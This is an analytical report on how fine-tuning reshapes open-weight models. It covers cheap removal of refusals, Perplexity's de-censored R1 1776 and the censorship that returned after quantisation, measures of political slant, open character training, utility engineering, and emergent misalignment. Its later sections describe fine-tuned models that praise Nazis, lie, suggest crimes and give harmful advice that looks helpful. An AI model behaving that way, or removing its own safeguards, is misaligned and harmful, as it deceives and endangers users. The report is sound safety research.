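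To check whether developers' training really takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions one token at a time. At position k in an answer, let p(v) be the post-trained model's probability that the next token is v, and q(v) the base model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

D_k = Σ_v p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) )

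In a simplified case with only two possible continuations, if the post-trained model gives the first a probability of 0.96 and the base model gives it 0.10, D_k is about 2.05. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.45, it is about 0.005. When Qi and colleagues calculated this divergence along the text of harmful answers, it was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so the post-trained model predicted the rest of a harmful answer much as the base model did.

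Ordinary training methods tend to produce this pattern. Supervised fine-tuning examples rarely include an answer that starts to help with a crime and then stops. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

The same pattern explains why removing refusals is cheap. In one of the 2024 experiments, six updates to the weights raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the first few tokens of the answers changed most. This alone doesn't prove that the shallow training caused the increase, since any fine-tuning that reverses a refusal has to change the opening. Better evidence is that fine-tuning did less damage when Qi and colleagues limited how much it could change the opening tokens.

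A model that refuses harmful requests still has the knowledge to carry them out. After fine-tuning on ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with requests across 11 categories of harmful tasks, and ten examples are too few to teach a model how to do hundreds of different tasks. Stanford HAI accordingly describes this kind of fine-tuning as removing guardrails and revealing behaviour that was already there. Lermen and colleagues found something similar with 103 requests about copyright, which their fine-tuning had not covered. By their totals, the fine-tuned model refused only about 12.

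*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) complicates this picture without overturning it. It reports that models' internal activity distinguishes harmful from harmless content more clearly as an answer goes on, though the signal appears mainly at certain markers in the conversation format and only weakly in the answer's own words. So the model has the information it would need to stop, but its training has not taught it to use that information to do so.

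Refusals also don't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that reordering the training examples roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe text. Between positions 20 and 100, well past the opening of a response, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. This made the models harder to push into a harmful answer during use, which is an easier standard to meet than keeping their refusals through further training. Developers have also tried other defences, including filtering the data a model first learns from.

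The explanation may not apply exactly to Kimi K2.5. Qi and colleagues studied models from 2023 and 2024 with about 7 billion parameters, which answered immediately, whereas newer models often reason at length first. Shallow refusals in K2.5 would explain the low cost of removing them, but the low cost could have other causes.

### Refusal rates, harm and values

A refusal rate is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Lermen and colleagues detected most refusals by searching for stock phrases, so an answer full of confident errors counted as compliance. Phrase-matching can also count compliance as refusal, because some models open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. Standard tests such as the ones Lermen and colleagues used consist largely of blunt requests, which developers train their models to recognise, so a 100% refusal rate on them doesn't mean that the original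 K2.5 would have refused every harmful request.

Removing a model's refusals matters more if the model stays capable. Llama 2 70B scored about the same on two multiple-choice tests after its refusals were removed. It scored 0.63 compared with 0.62 for the original on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 0.83 compared with 0.82 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A model could still do well on both after losing some of its ability to carry out long tasks. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article from CTC at West Point in a counter-terrorism journal, says that removal has worked on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, but that at this scale the outcome is uncertain and performance often suffers. None of these results measure how much real help such models could give with weapons or hacking, which takes specialists to test.

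A model's refusals are part of its values, but removing them doesn't give it new ones. The model becomes more obedient, and what it does depends on its user's aims. Making it pursue a particular cause unprompted, or favour one government's account of history, would still take further work.

In his article for CTC at West Point, Adam Hadley notes that removing refusals can also make a model behave significantly differently from the original in other ways. K2.5's drop from 100% to 5% on harm tests doesn't show whether its other priorities shifted too. Finding out would require repeated value questions like those in *Value Drifts*.

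### Altered models in circulation

The need for an expert offers only limited protection, because one person can do the work and everyone else can download the result. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, counts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, including hundreds derived from OpenAI's gpt-oss. "Abliterated" usually means that someone has removed the model's ability to refuse. If an altered model costs $1,000 to make and a thousand people download it, the removal costs a dollar per person.

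In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that Hadley directs, published a benchmark that included two altered models of this kind. The testers sent 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, requests for help with terrorism and graded almost 2,500 answers. The two altered models, which third parties had built and posted on mainstream sites, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests (*AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, 2026).

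Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals. If every model received the same number of requests, and the altered ones refused whatever they did not comply with, the other 25 refused outright only about 61% of the time. The gap between them and the altered models is large, but much smaller than the drop from 100% to 5% on K2.5. The intact models' refusals also varied by topic. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. Whether a model was open or closed did not predict its rank. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best, while two unaltered models from the French company Mistral ranked at the bottom with the altered pair.

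The benchmark is a pilot. It tested 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse, in English, using single questions with no follow-up, and Tech Against Terrorism reasonably describes its figures for intact models as a minimum. The two altered models scored 89% and 100%, so their figures could not rise much, and they cannot represent the thousands of other altered models. The organisation also campaigns for more testing of this kind and funded the work itself.

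Toh and Jain also conclude that a developer's safety evaluation applies to the version it tested and is a poor guide to the altered copies others make from it. This is true of refusals but less true of knowledge, since a test of what a model can do with its refusals removed would still be informative about most altered copies.

Hadley wants developers to try removing their own models' safeguards before release and publish the results. He knew of no major open-weight release that had come with such a test. The April evaluation had largely settled whether a frontier open-weight model can lose its guardrails, at least for K2.5, one of the strongest open models of early 2026, so he goes too far in suggesting that nobody had. His point holds better for Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published that July. K3 uses about three times as many parameters per token as K2, so removing its refusals would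 still take less than $2,000 of computing if the cost rose in proportion. That is an extrapolation from one result, and K3's size could make the work harder in ways other than computing cost.

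## R1 1776 and the replacement of political answers

A model that no longer refuses questions may still give the answers its first developer wanted. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, released the weights of R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to deal openly with subjects on which the original either refused to answer or repeated the Chinese government's position. The name refers to the American Declaration of Independence. R1 1776 is the clearest public case of one company replacing political answers that another company had put into an open-weight model.

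### What Perplexity changed

Perplexity wanted to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship from R1 and keep its reasoning ability, according to *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the procedure. Experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise these topics in several languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts, leaving out any that contained personal information. It then produced a factual answer to each prompt, with written reasoning in R1's style, and fine-tuned R1 on the results.

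The computation was probably cheap. If the answers were as long as the ones DeepSeek used to distil R1, they came to about 214 million tokens, and one pass through them took

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (214 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

At the speed assumed earlier for K3, that would take about 33 hours on an H100 and cost less than $100 in rent. As with K3, memory, data and skilled labour almost certainly cost far more.

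Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 prompts about commonly censored subjects. Human annotators and language models rated how evasive or sanitised each answer was. They judged that R1 1776 censored none of its answers, compared with about 85% for the original R1, 73% for DeepSeek-V3, 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none for GPT-4o. On four tests of language and mathematics, R1 1776 scored within a few tenths of a point of the original, except on AIME 2024, where it scored 79.8% and the original scored 80.96%, a difference of about a third of one problem on a 30-problem test.

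These figures come from Perplexity, and they don't establish its claim that the model is "unbiased, accurate, and factual", because an answer can be direct and still be wrong or one-sided. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that Perplexity didn't disclose the sources of its replacement answers. The test prompts covered the same kinds of subject as the training prompts, so a perfect score is little evidence of how the model answers on subjects that nobody had listed.

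### When the old answers came back

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches for refusals without a fixed list of questions. The program prompts a model to name subjects it avoids, uses each one to find more, and then separately checks whether the model refuses requests about them. It found about 30 of the 36 topics that Tulu 3, a model whose developers published their training data, had learned to refuse.

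Rager and colleagues ran the program on a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, which descends from Meta's Llama 3.3. Meta's model answered questions on all the China-related topics in their comparison. The version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs refused them, so the training had passed on R1's political refusals along with its reasoning. Perplexity's version answered them again, in English and Chinese. But when the researchers ran it with its weights rounded to eight bits, it refused ten groups of topics, including human rights, the COVID-19 pandemic and the status of Taiwan and Tibet.

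Rounding, or quantisation, is a common way to save memory. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service ran the rounded model, although the company had evaluated the unrounded one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025, about seven weeks after the release.

An informal post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, suggests an explanation. Rounded weights can only take values that are a fixed step s apart:

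Q(w) = s × round(w / s)

If s is 0.01, rounding turns a weight of 0.052 into 0.05. It would do the same if fine-tuning had moved that weight to 0.054, so the change would be lost. The post offers this as a guess, and it can't be a complete explanation. A weight close to a rounding boundary can jump by a full step even if fine-tuning barely moves it, and over billions of weights such jumps should roughly make up for the lost changes. But rounding does add noise, and the new answers seem to have been less resistant to it than the old refusals. The rounded model wrote no reasoning before refusing to explain Tiananmen, and DeepSeek's version had done the same in 96% of the refusals that Rager and colleagues examined. This suggests that the effects of DeepSeek's training were still in the weights.

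On 4 March 2025, China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, reported that the free version of R1 1776 treated most contentious subjects with more nuance in English but gave largely unaltered answers in Chinese. The model's Chinese answers included the claims that Taiwan had been "an inalienable part of China since ancient times" and that the government had done an excellent job in Xinjiang.

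These tests came before Perplexity's fix, so rounding may have contributed to the result. But rounding doesn't explain it well, because Rager and colleagues' rounded model refused in both languages, whereas China Media Project got fluent answers in the government's favour. It is unclear whether the corrected model still follows the official line in Chinese. China Media Project criticised the model's Chinese answers again in a later article, but reused its example from March. Rager and colleagues also tested the unrounded model, but their program detects refusals, not slanted answers.

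China Media Project had already found that a model can still give slanted answers after its refusals are removed. It tested a small R1 model that users had modified in this way. When asked in Chinese for the death toll of the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, in which badly built schools collapsed on thousands of children, the model looked only for official figures. When asked in English how many people in Taiwan identify as Taiwanese, it answered 50–60% and then cast doubt on the surveys. When asked how many people in the UK identify as Scottish, it gave a percentage without questioning it. Perplexity therefore had good reason to train R1 to give new answers and not just remove its refusals.

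### How researchers measure political alignment

Refusals are fairly easy to count, but measuring a slant requires something to compare the answers with. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a list of CCP positions. It asks a model a set of questions, works out what share of the relevant positions each answer agrees with, and averages the shares. If question i has k_i relevant positions and the answer agrees with m_i of them, the score over N questions is

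S = (100% / N) × Σ (m_i / k_i)

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish and Arabic. R1-0528, the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese, and CAISI calls it the most censored Chinese model it has tested. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B was in the same comparison, so it must have been less censored than R1-0528. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions, so these scores aren't comparable with those in its earlier DeepSeek report.

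A model would score 25% if it agreed with one position in four on every question, or with every position on a quarter of the questions and none on the rest, so a score of 26% doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers were propaganda. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) counts whole answers instead and reports much higher figures. Human reviewers read 128 answers in Chinese, 32 from each of four models, and found the government's framing in 94% of Qwen's and 78% of DeepSeek-R1's. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 answered all 32 questions accurately and in detail in English, but in Chinese it refused those on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, though it evidently had the information.

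The number of refusals can be a very poor guide to slant. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, clearly refused only 13 of them, so it is almost free of censorship by that measure. But a different Qwen model is worse than DeepSeek when measured by the number of framings in its Chinese answers.

A third approach, used in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), measures how far a model's answers deviate from those of other models, without choosing a correct answer. On 100 questions about China, DeepSeek-R1 deviated more than the comparison models in all ten categories, but the copy that Amazon hosts did not. Most of the comparison models were Western, and the paper acknowledges that Chinese ones could have given a different result.

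Kimi's answers also depend on where it is hosted. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, found that the downloadable Kimi K2 Thinking kept close to the official line. On Moonshot's own website, where the model could search the internet, it gave more balanced answers on some of the same subjects, but other answers were cut off midway.

Answers in English are not always freer, either. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders reports in *Controlling information in the age of AI* that hosted Chinese chatbots censored English, French and Japanese answers almost as heavily as Mandarin ones. Colville and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model aggressively defended the government's actions in Xinjiang in English but cited criticism from Amnesty International in Thai and Hindi. A company that checks a retrained model in only one or two languages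 can easily miss such differences.

### Rozado's left, right and centrist models

David Rozado, who studies political bias in AI, showed that it takes little to give a model chosen political views in early 2023, two years before R1 1776. He fine-tuned a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and half-jokingly named it RightWingGPT. As he explains in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), he designed it to favour the traditional family, Christian morality, low taxes and little regulation, because ChatGPT leaned the other way.

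He chose the example answers by hand, drawing some of them from the views of conservative voters and of writers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman. He then used another GPT model to reword them, which enlarged the set to 5,282 pairs of prompts and answers. According to *The Crazy Years*, a forum page that reproduces his account, the computing for all the trials, training and testing cost less than $300. The finished model consistently gave right-leaning answers to political questions, according to a Manhattan Institute brief.

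Rozado later worked on LeftWingGPT, a new RightWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT, which was meant to combine responsible views from across the political spectrum. LeftWingGPT was trained on 34,434 pieces of text, including articles from The Atlantic and The New Yorker, excerpts from books by left-leaning writers and synthetic answers, according to a preprint quoted in The Western Journal's *Chilling*. The Fulcrum describes a chatbot that showed all three models' answers side by side.

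To check the results without a questionnaire, Rozado compared the models' wording with speeches in the US Congress. He used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is small when two bodies of text use words with similar frequencies:

lean = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

A negative number means a model writes more like a Democrat. LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT leaned the way he had trained them to. All the public chatbots he analysed leaned Democratic, and base models did too, but less strongly.

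These experiments are good evidence that a few thousand examples can move a model to a chosen place on the political spectrum. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda did something similar in *PoliTune*, training open Llama and Mistral models on pairs of left- and right-leaning answers. But a model's vocabulary and its answers to political questions are close to what the training data contained, so they don't show how it would judge a case that conservatives or progressives disagree about among themselves.

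### Effects on other subjects

Work on larger models suggests that new political answers do spread beyond the subjects of the training data, and not always where the trainer wants. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote 200 questions about economics and answered each in three ways: right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced. The answers were dry, factually defensible and mild enough to pass OpenAI's moderation. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and measured the change in political lean on other subjects:

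Δ = average lean after fine-tuning − average lean before

Training on the right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on most subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, and training on the left-leaning ones moved it to the left. Its answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing hardly changed, and neither did its accuracy in school mathematics. Training on the balanced answers also moved the model slightly to the right of OpenAI's original. Putting five training examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, shifted answers in the same direction but by less.

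Graham and colleagues asked the models open-ended questions about their views of various groups of people. The copy trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time, and the original never did. A language model scored these answers, but multiple-choice questions that needed no judge showed the same pattern of shifts across subjects. The effect also appeared in Google's open-weight Gemma 3.

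*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned four models on six political topics, using a single processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. It found that some internal units responded to politics in general and others to a specific topic. Training that changes the general units would affect every political subject, which may explain how fine-tuning on one topic changes a model's answers on others.

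Perplexity used 200 times as many examples as Graham and colleagues, all on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Because the two datasets were quite different, this comparison does not show that R1 1776's answers on abortion or taxation changed. But Perplexity's tests of mathematics and general knowledge would not have detected such a change.

Pre-training may explain why answers in Chinese are harder to change. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in Nature that a state can influence models it doesn't regulate, because its media end up in their training data. Fortune (2026) reports that they trained Llama 2 13B further on 64,000 texts scripted by the Chinese state, and the model then called China democratic. Claude Sonnet, an American model, gave answers more favourable to China 68.8% of the time when prompted in Chinese. If R1's slant in Chinese comes partly from the Chinese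 text it was pre-trained on, the slant affects far more than 300 topics.

### National versions of open models

Companies elsewhere have adapted Chinese open models for their own countries, sometimes with government backing. Shortly after R1 came out, the Indian company Ola appeared to offer a version that answered questions about China which DeepSeek's own version refused. When users asked for anything critical of Narendra Modi's government, it responded that the topic was beyond its abilities, according to China Media Project. Another Indian company advertised DeepSeek as the country's first "sovereign" AI without retraining it, and the model's answers to Indian users implied that disputed parts of the Himalayas were Chinese.

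Colville and colleagues describe several more, including NurAI, which the Malaysian company Zetrix built on DeepSeek-V3 with help from DeepSeek's staff. NurAI is supposed to follow Islamic law. Asked in English about LGBT rights in Malaysia and Indonesia, it stressed the community's suffering, but in Malay and Indonesian it urged LGBT people to turn to Allah and reform themselves. It gave balanced information about "the history of Taiwan as its own country", but when the testers misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China.

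A Qwen-based model from a university in the United Arab Emirates gave the facts about Emirati abuses in Yemeni prisons when answering in English, but called the same information unreliable when answering in Arabic. In Japan, Abeja received about $647,000 from the economy ministry to develop new models, and it uses Qwen2.5 as a base. When testers called a disputed group of islands by its Japanese name, Senkaku, Abeja's model acknowledged Japanese control. When they added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it said the islands belonged to China.

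Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of them Chinese, and found official Chinese framing in all of the models. The study was qualitative, with three attempts per question, and was funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. It shows that such answers occur in adapted models, but not how often an ordinary user would see them.

### Correction or substitution

DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* takes the favourable view that Perplexity corrected a fault when it made R1 1776. It calls the project a positive effort to make a model reflect its user's values. The case for this view is strong on questions of fact. Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and a model whose answers omit this is less useful to anyone who asks, whatever their politics.

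Critics reply that Perplexity replaced one government's politics with another's. A Hugging Face user, lzh7522, complained in *Ethical issue(s)* that Perplexity had collected data only on topics censored in China and so produced another biased model. The blog post *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025) also objects to the patriotic name. The choice of topics is weak evidence of bias, since anyone repairing a model will concentrate on the parts that don't work. It would be stronger evidence if R1 1776 were less candid about the US government than about China's, but Perplexity's published tests don't cover this.

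The critics have a better case on questions that facts alone can't settle, such as how to describe the status of Taiwan. Perplexity had to decide what counted as a fair answer, and another company could reasonably have decided differently. CAISI's score has a similar limitation. According to Lingua Sinica, the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, to test Chinese models for "alignment with CCP talking points and censorship". A model could get a perfect score on such a test by repeating the State Department's positions.

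"Correction" is still the better description of most of what Perplexity is known to have done, because the original model refused so many questions that have factual answers. But nobody has shown that R1 1776 is unbiased. Ola's version shows that the same kind of adaptation can lift one government's restrictions and impose another's.

### Listed topics and new ones

The published results for R1 1776 show new answers on the topics Perplexity listed, at least in English and at full precision. They don't show that the model became generally sceptical of governments' claims. The return of refusals after its weights were rounded, and NurAI's reaction to a single apostrophe, suggest that retraining can suppress the old behaviour without removing it.

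The original behaviour also extended beyond any list of subjects that China censors. CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whatever the country's relations with China. A developer who had covered Tibet and Tiananmen thoroughly could still miss a slanted answer about a minority in Africa.

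Graham and colleagues' results, however, make it plausible that the 40,000 candid answers also changed how R1 1776 handles subjects outside the list. Examining the model's internal activity could help test this. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Qwen3 associated with agreement with the Chinese government. The researchers set each pattern to 17 different strengths and had Claude rate the answers to 30 sensitive questions. If the DeepSeek-R1 pattern were equally active in R1 1776, Perplexity would have trained the model to answer differently without weakening the pattern.

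A simpler test would be to leave some of the 300 topics out of the training data and then question the model about them in both Chinese and English, using the rounded version that customers use. The test should also cover other governments, including the American one. A model that applied the same standard to every government would have learned something more general than a set of answers, and teaching it that would be closer to training a whole character.

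## Training a chosen character, and the changes nobody chose

To give a model a general character, rather than just new answers on a list of topics, a developer has to describe the character and then train the model to show it. Anthropic and OpenAI do this with their own models but have not published all the details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built what they believe is the first open version of the method and released its code, data and finished models. Their results suggest that an outsider can give a model a recognisable character for very little money. Fine-tuning can also produce a character that the developer did not intend.

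### A character from ten sentences

The process starts with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements that describe the character. Maiya and colleagues wrote 11 of them. Most describe a manner, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant, but three describe something closer to values. The "flourishing" assistant tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity above everything else, the "loving" one cares about all living beings, and the "misaligned" one gives harmful advice that looks helpful. The researchers trained each character into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. All three models had already been through their developers' post-training, so the new character had to replace the usual helpful assistant.

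Training begins with a stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which acts as the teacher. It answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the student model answers the same prompts without it. The student then learns to prefer the teacher's answers to its own through direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. If y⁺ is the teacher's answer, y⁻ the student's own, p the student's current probability of giving an answer and p₀ its probability before training, the main part of the loss is

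L = −ln σ( β × [ ln(p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − ln(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1. Once the teacher's answer has become about 22,000 times as likely relative to the student's, the bracket is 10 and the loss has fallen to 0.31. That takes less than it seems to. In an answer of 200 tokens, making each token about 5% more likely is enough.

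After that, the model writes its own training data. It answers each of ten prompts about itself 1,000 times, such as a request for an encyclopedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. In one biography, the nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Fine-tuning on the resulting 12,000 texts is meant to fill in details that ten sentences leave out. The idea comes partly from research on subliminal learning.

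All the training uses LoRA and is very cheap. If the 12,000 texts averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them would cost about $11 at Tinker's price for an 8-billion-parameter model. Writing and testing the constitutions probably cost much more, because Maiya and colleagues revised the wording after seeing how early versions behaved.

### How well the character held

A model's description of its own personality is a poor guide to how it behaves, so Maiya and colleagues looked at its choices. They told the model to choose one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, and to answer an ordinary user's message with that trait, without saying which it had chosen. GLM 4.5 Air then judged which trait the answer showed. They calculated an Elo score for each of about 150 traits from 25,000 such choices.

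Training on either the flourishing or the loving constitution made Llama much less likely to choose traits such as arrogance. The flourishing version leaned more towards ethical traits and less towards flattery, while the loving version was gentler. The constitutions describe only the traits the model should have, so the fall in opposite traits suggests that Llama learned more than the listed sentences. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so the same short text had moved models from three companies to similar characters.

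Maiya and colleagues then tried to make the models drop their characters. The models answered 500 prompts from a dataset not used in training, each followed by an instruction to stop any role-play and respond naturally. A separate classifier guessed from the answer which of the 11 characters the model had been given. When only the system prompt had set the character, the model often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity while it runs, preserved the character well in Llama and Gemma but badly in Qwen. The trained characters held up best on average.

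They also placed an ordinary answer from the original model in the conversation and asked the trained model to continue. The classifier's F1 score, where 1 means no mistakes, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without the self-written data, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen.

These prompts were new to the models, but the tests mostly measured how the models expressed themselves. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refused, and so did its caring, casual, protective and poetic versions, each in a different tone. A classifier can recognise a poetic refusal even if the model weighs harm as it did before. GLM 4.5 Air also served as both teacher and judge of the traits, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may make the evaluation circular.

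They also understate the side effects. They say that only the misaligned character caused notable losses on five standard tests. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and to 47.4% with the loving one. Both drops are well outside the margin of error, and the flourishing character was meant to be especially candid.

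### A simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to install a set of priorities instead of a personality. To measure priorities, they make a model choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and repeat each question several times in both orders. The choices are hypothetical, and Mazeika and colleagues class them as stated preferences, but they can reveal priorities that a direct question does not. From GPT-4o's choices, the researchers calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though asking it directly may produce a denial of any such preference.

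To turn the choices into numbers, they give each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is one unit better than y and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

They then tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people picked at random to represent the public. No real citizens took part. Llama 3.3 70B played six citizens for each question, using profiles drawn from US census data and a party, Democrat or Republican, chosen at random. If four of the six voted for A, the target probability p was 0.67. Fine-tuning moved Llama 3.1 8B towards these targets by minimising

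L = −p ln P(A) − (1 − p) ln P(B)

A further term in the loss kept the model's internal activity on general instructions close to what it had been before.

On 2,550 test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The questions were new to it, but the outcomes in them almost certainly were not. Training and test questions all came from one pool of 373 outcomes, and each outcome appeared on average in

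2 × 10,196 / 373 ≈ 55

training questions. A model that had learned a rough score for every outcome could answer most of the test by comparing two scores. That is a sign of consistent preferences, but it doesn't show how the model would judge an outcome from outside the pool.

Mazeika and colleagues also report that the model became visibly less politically biased, and they take this as evidence of significant generalization. Some of the outcomes in their experiments are policies, such as a national carbon tax, so this test may also have been close to the training data. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the model named the option it gave the highest utility 36.6% of the time before retraining and 30.0% afterwards. So even a model that agrees with the assembly on nine out of ten forced choices may follow other priorities when it answers freely.

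### Six thousand examples of insecure code

Fine-tuning can also change far more than the trainer intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

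The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, suspect a selection effect, and 6% is the fairer estimate. That is still surprisingly high for a model fine-tuned only on code.

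Two control experiments help to explain the change. A model trained to answer the same requests with secure code stayed normal. So did a model trained on the same insecure code when the requests in the training data gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as teaching a security class. Insecure code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that the purpose mattered, because a well-meaning assistant could write flawed code for a teacher, but giving it to someone who wants working code suggests malicious intent.

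Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals seen in Kimi K2.5. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while giving malicious answers to open questions. A test that only counts refusals could miss this behavior.

The effect does not depend on code either. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. When a user wanted to make money quickly, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because subtle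 errors are also harder to find in a dataset. A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed about as much as the ordinary one.

### Tests on larger models

Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each on secure code and another on insecure code, and had the copies complete 240 sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. For a sentence about being betrayed by a trusted person, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down and shooting them.

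The table gives the difference between the two copies' average scores in two separate training runs. A positive number means the insecure copy did worse.

| Model | Total parameters | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
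| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No effect | No effect |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B changed significantly in both runs. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that larger models are more susceptible and that the effect is consistent only above 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds some support, reporting that training on insecure code reduced alignment in Qwen3-235B and the newer Qwen3.5-397B, as well as in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

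The threshold probably applies only to insecure code, though. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another study in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on bad medical advice. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* describes further work in which bad medical, financial and sports advice caused misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, even with a rank-1 LoRA. The choice of examples can therefore matter more than the size of the model. The largest open model in these tests, DeepSeek-V3.1, has less than a quarter of Kimi K3's parameters, so the tests leave some doubt about how K3 would react.

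In the affected models, the broad change came late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein trained for 40 steps of 128 examples each. After eight steps, or about 1,000 examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task in both runs and showed no significant broad change. Across all the affected runs, stopping before the broad change appeared preserved 93% of the task on average, though only 75% in one run of Qwen3-235B. Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment an avoidable training artifact. That description is fair if the trainer saves the model at every stage and tests it for malice, but a company that doesn't know its data is bad has little reason to do so.

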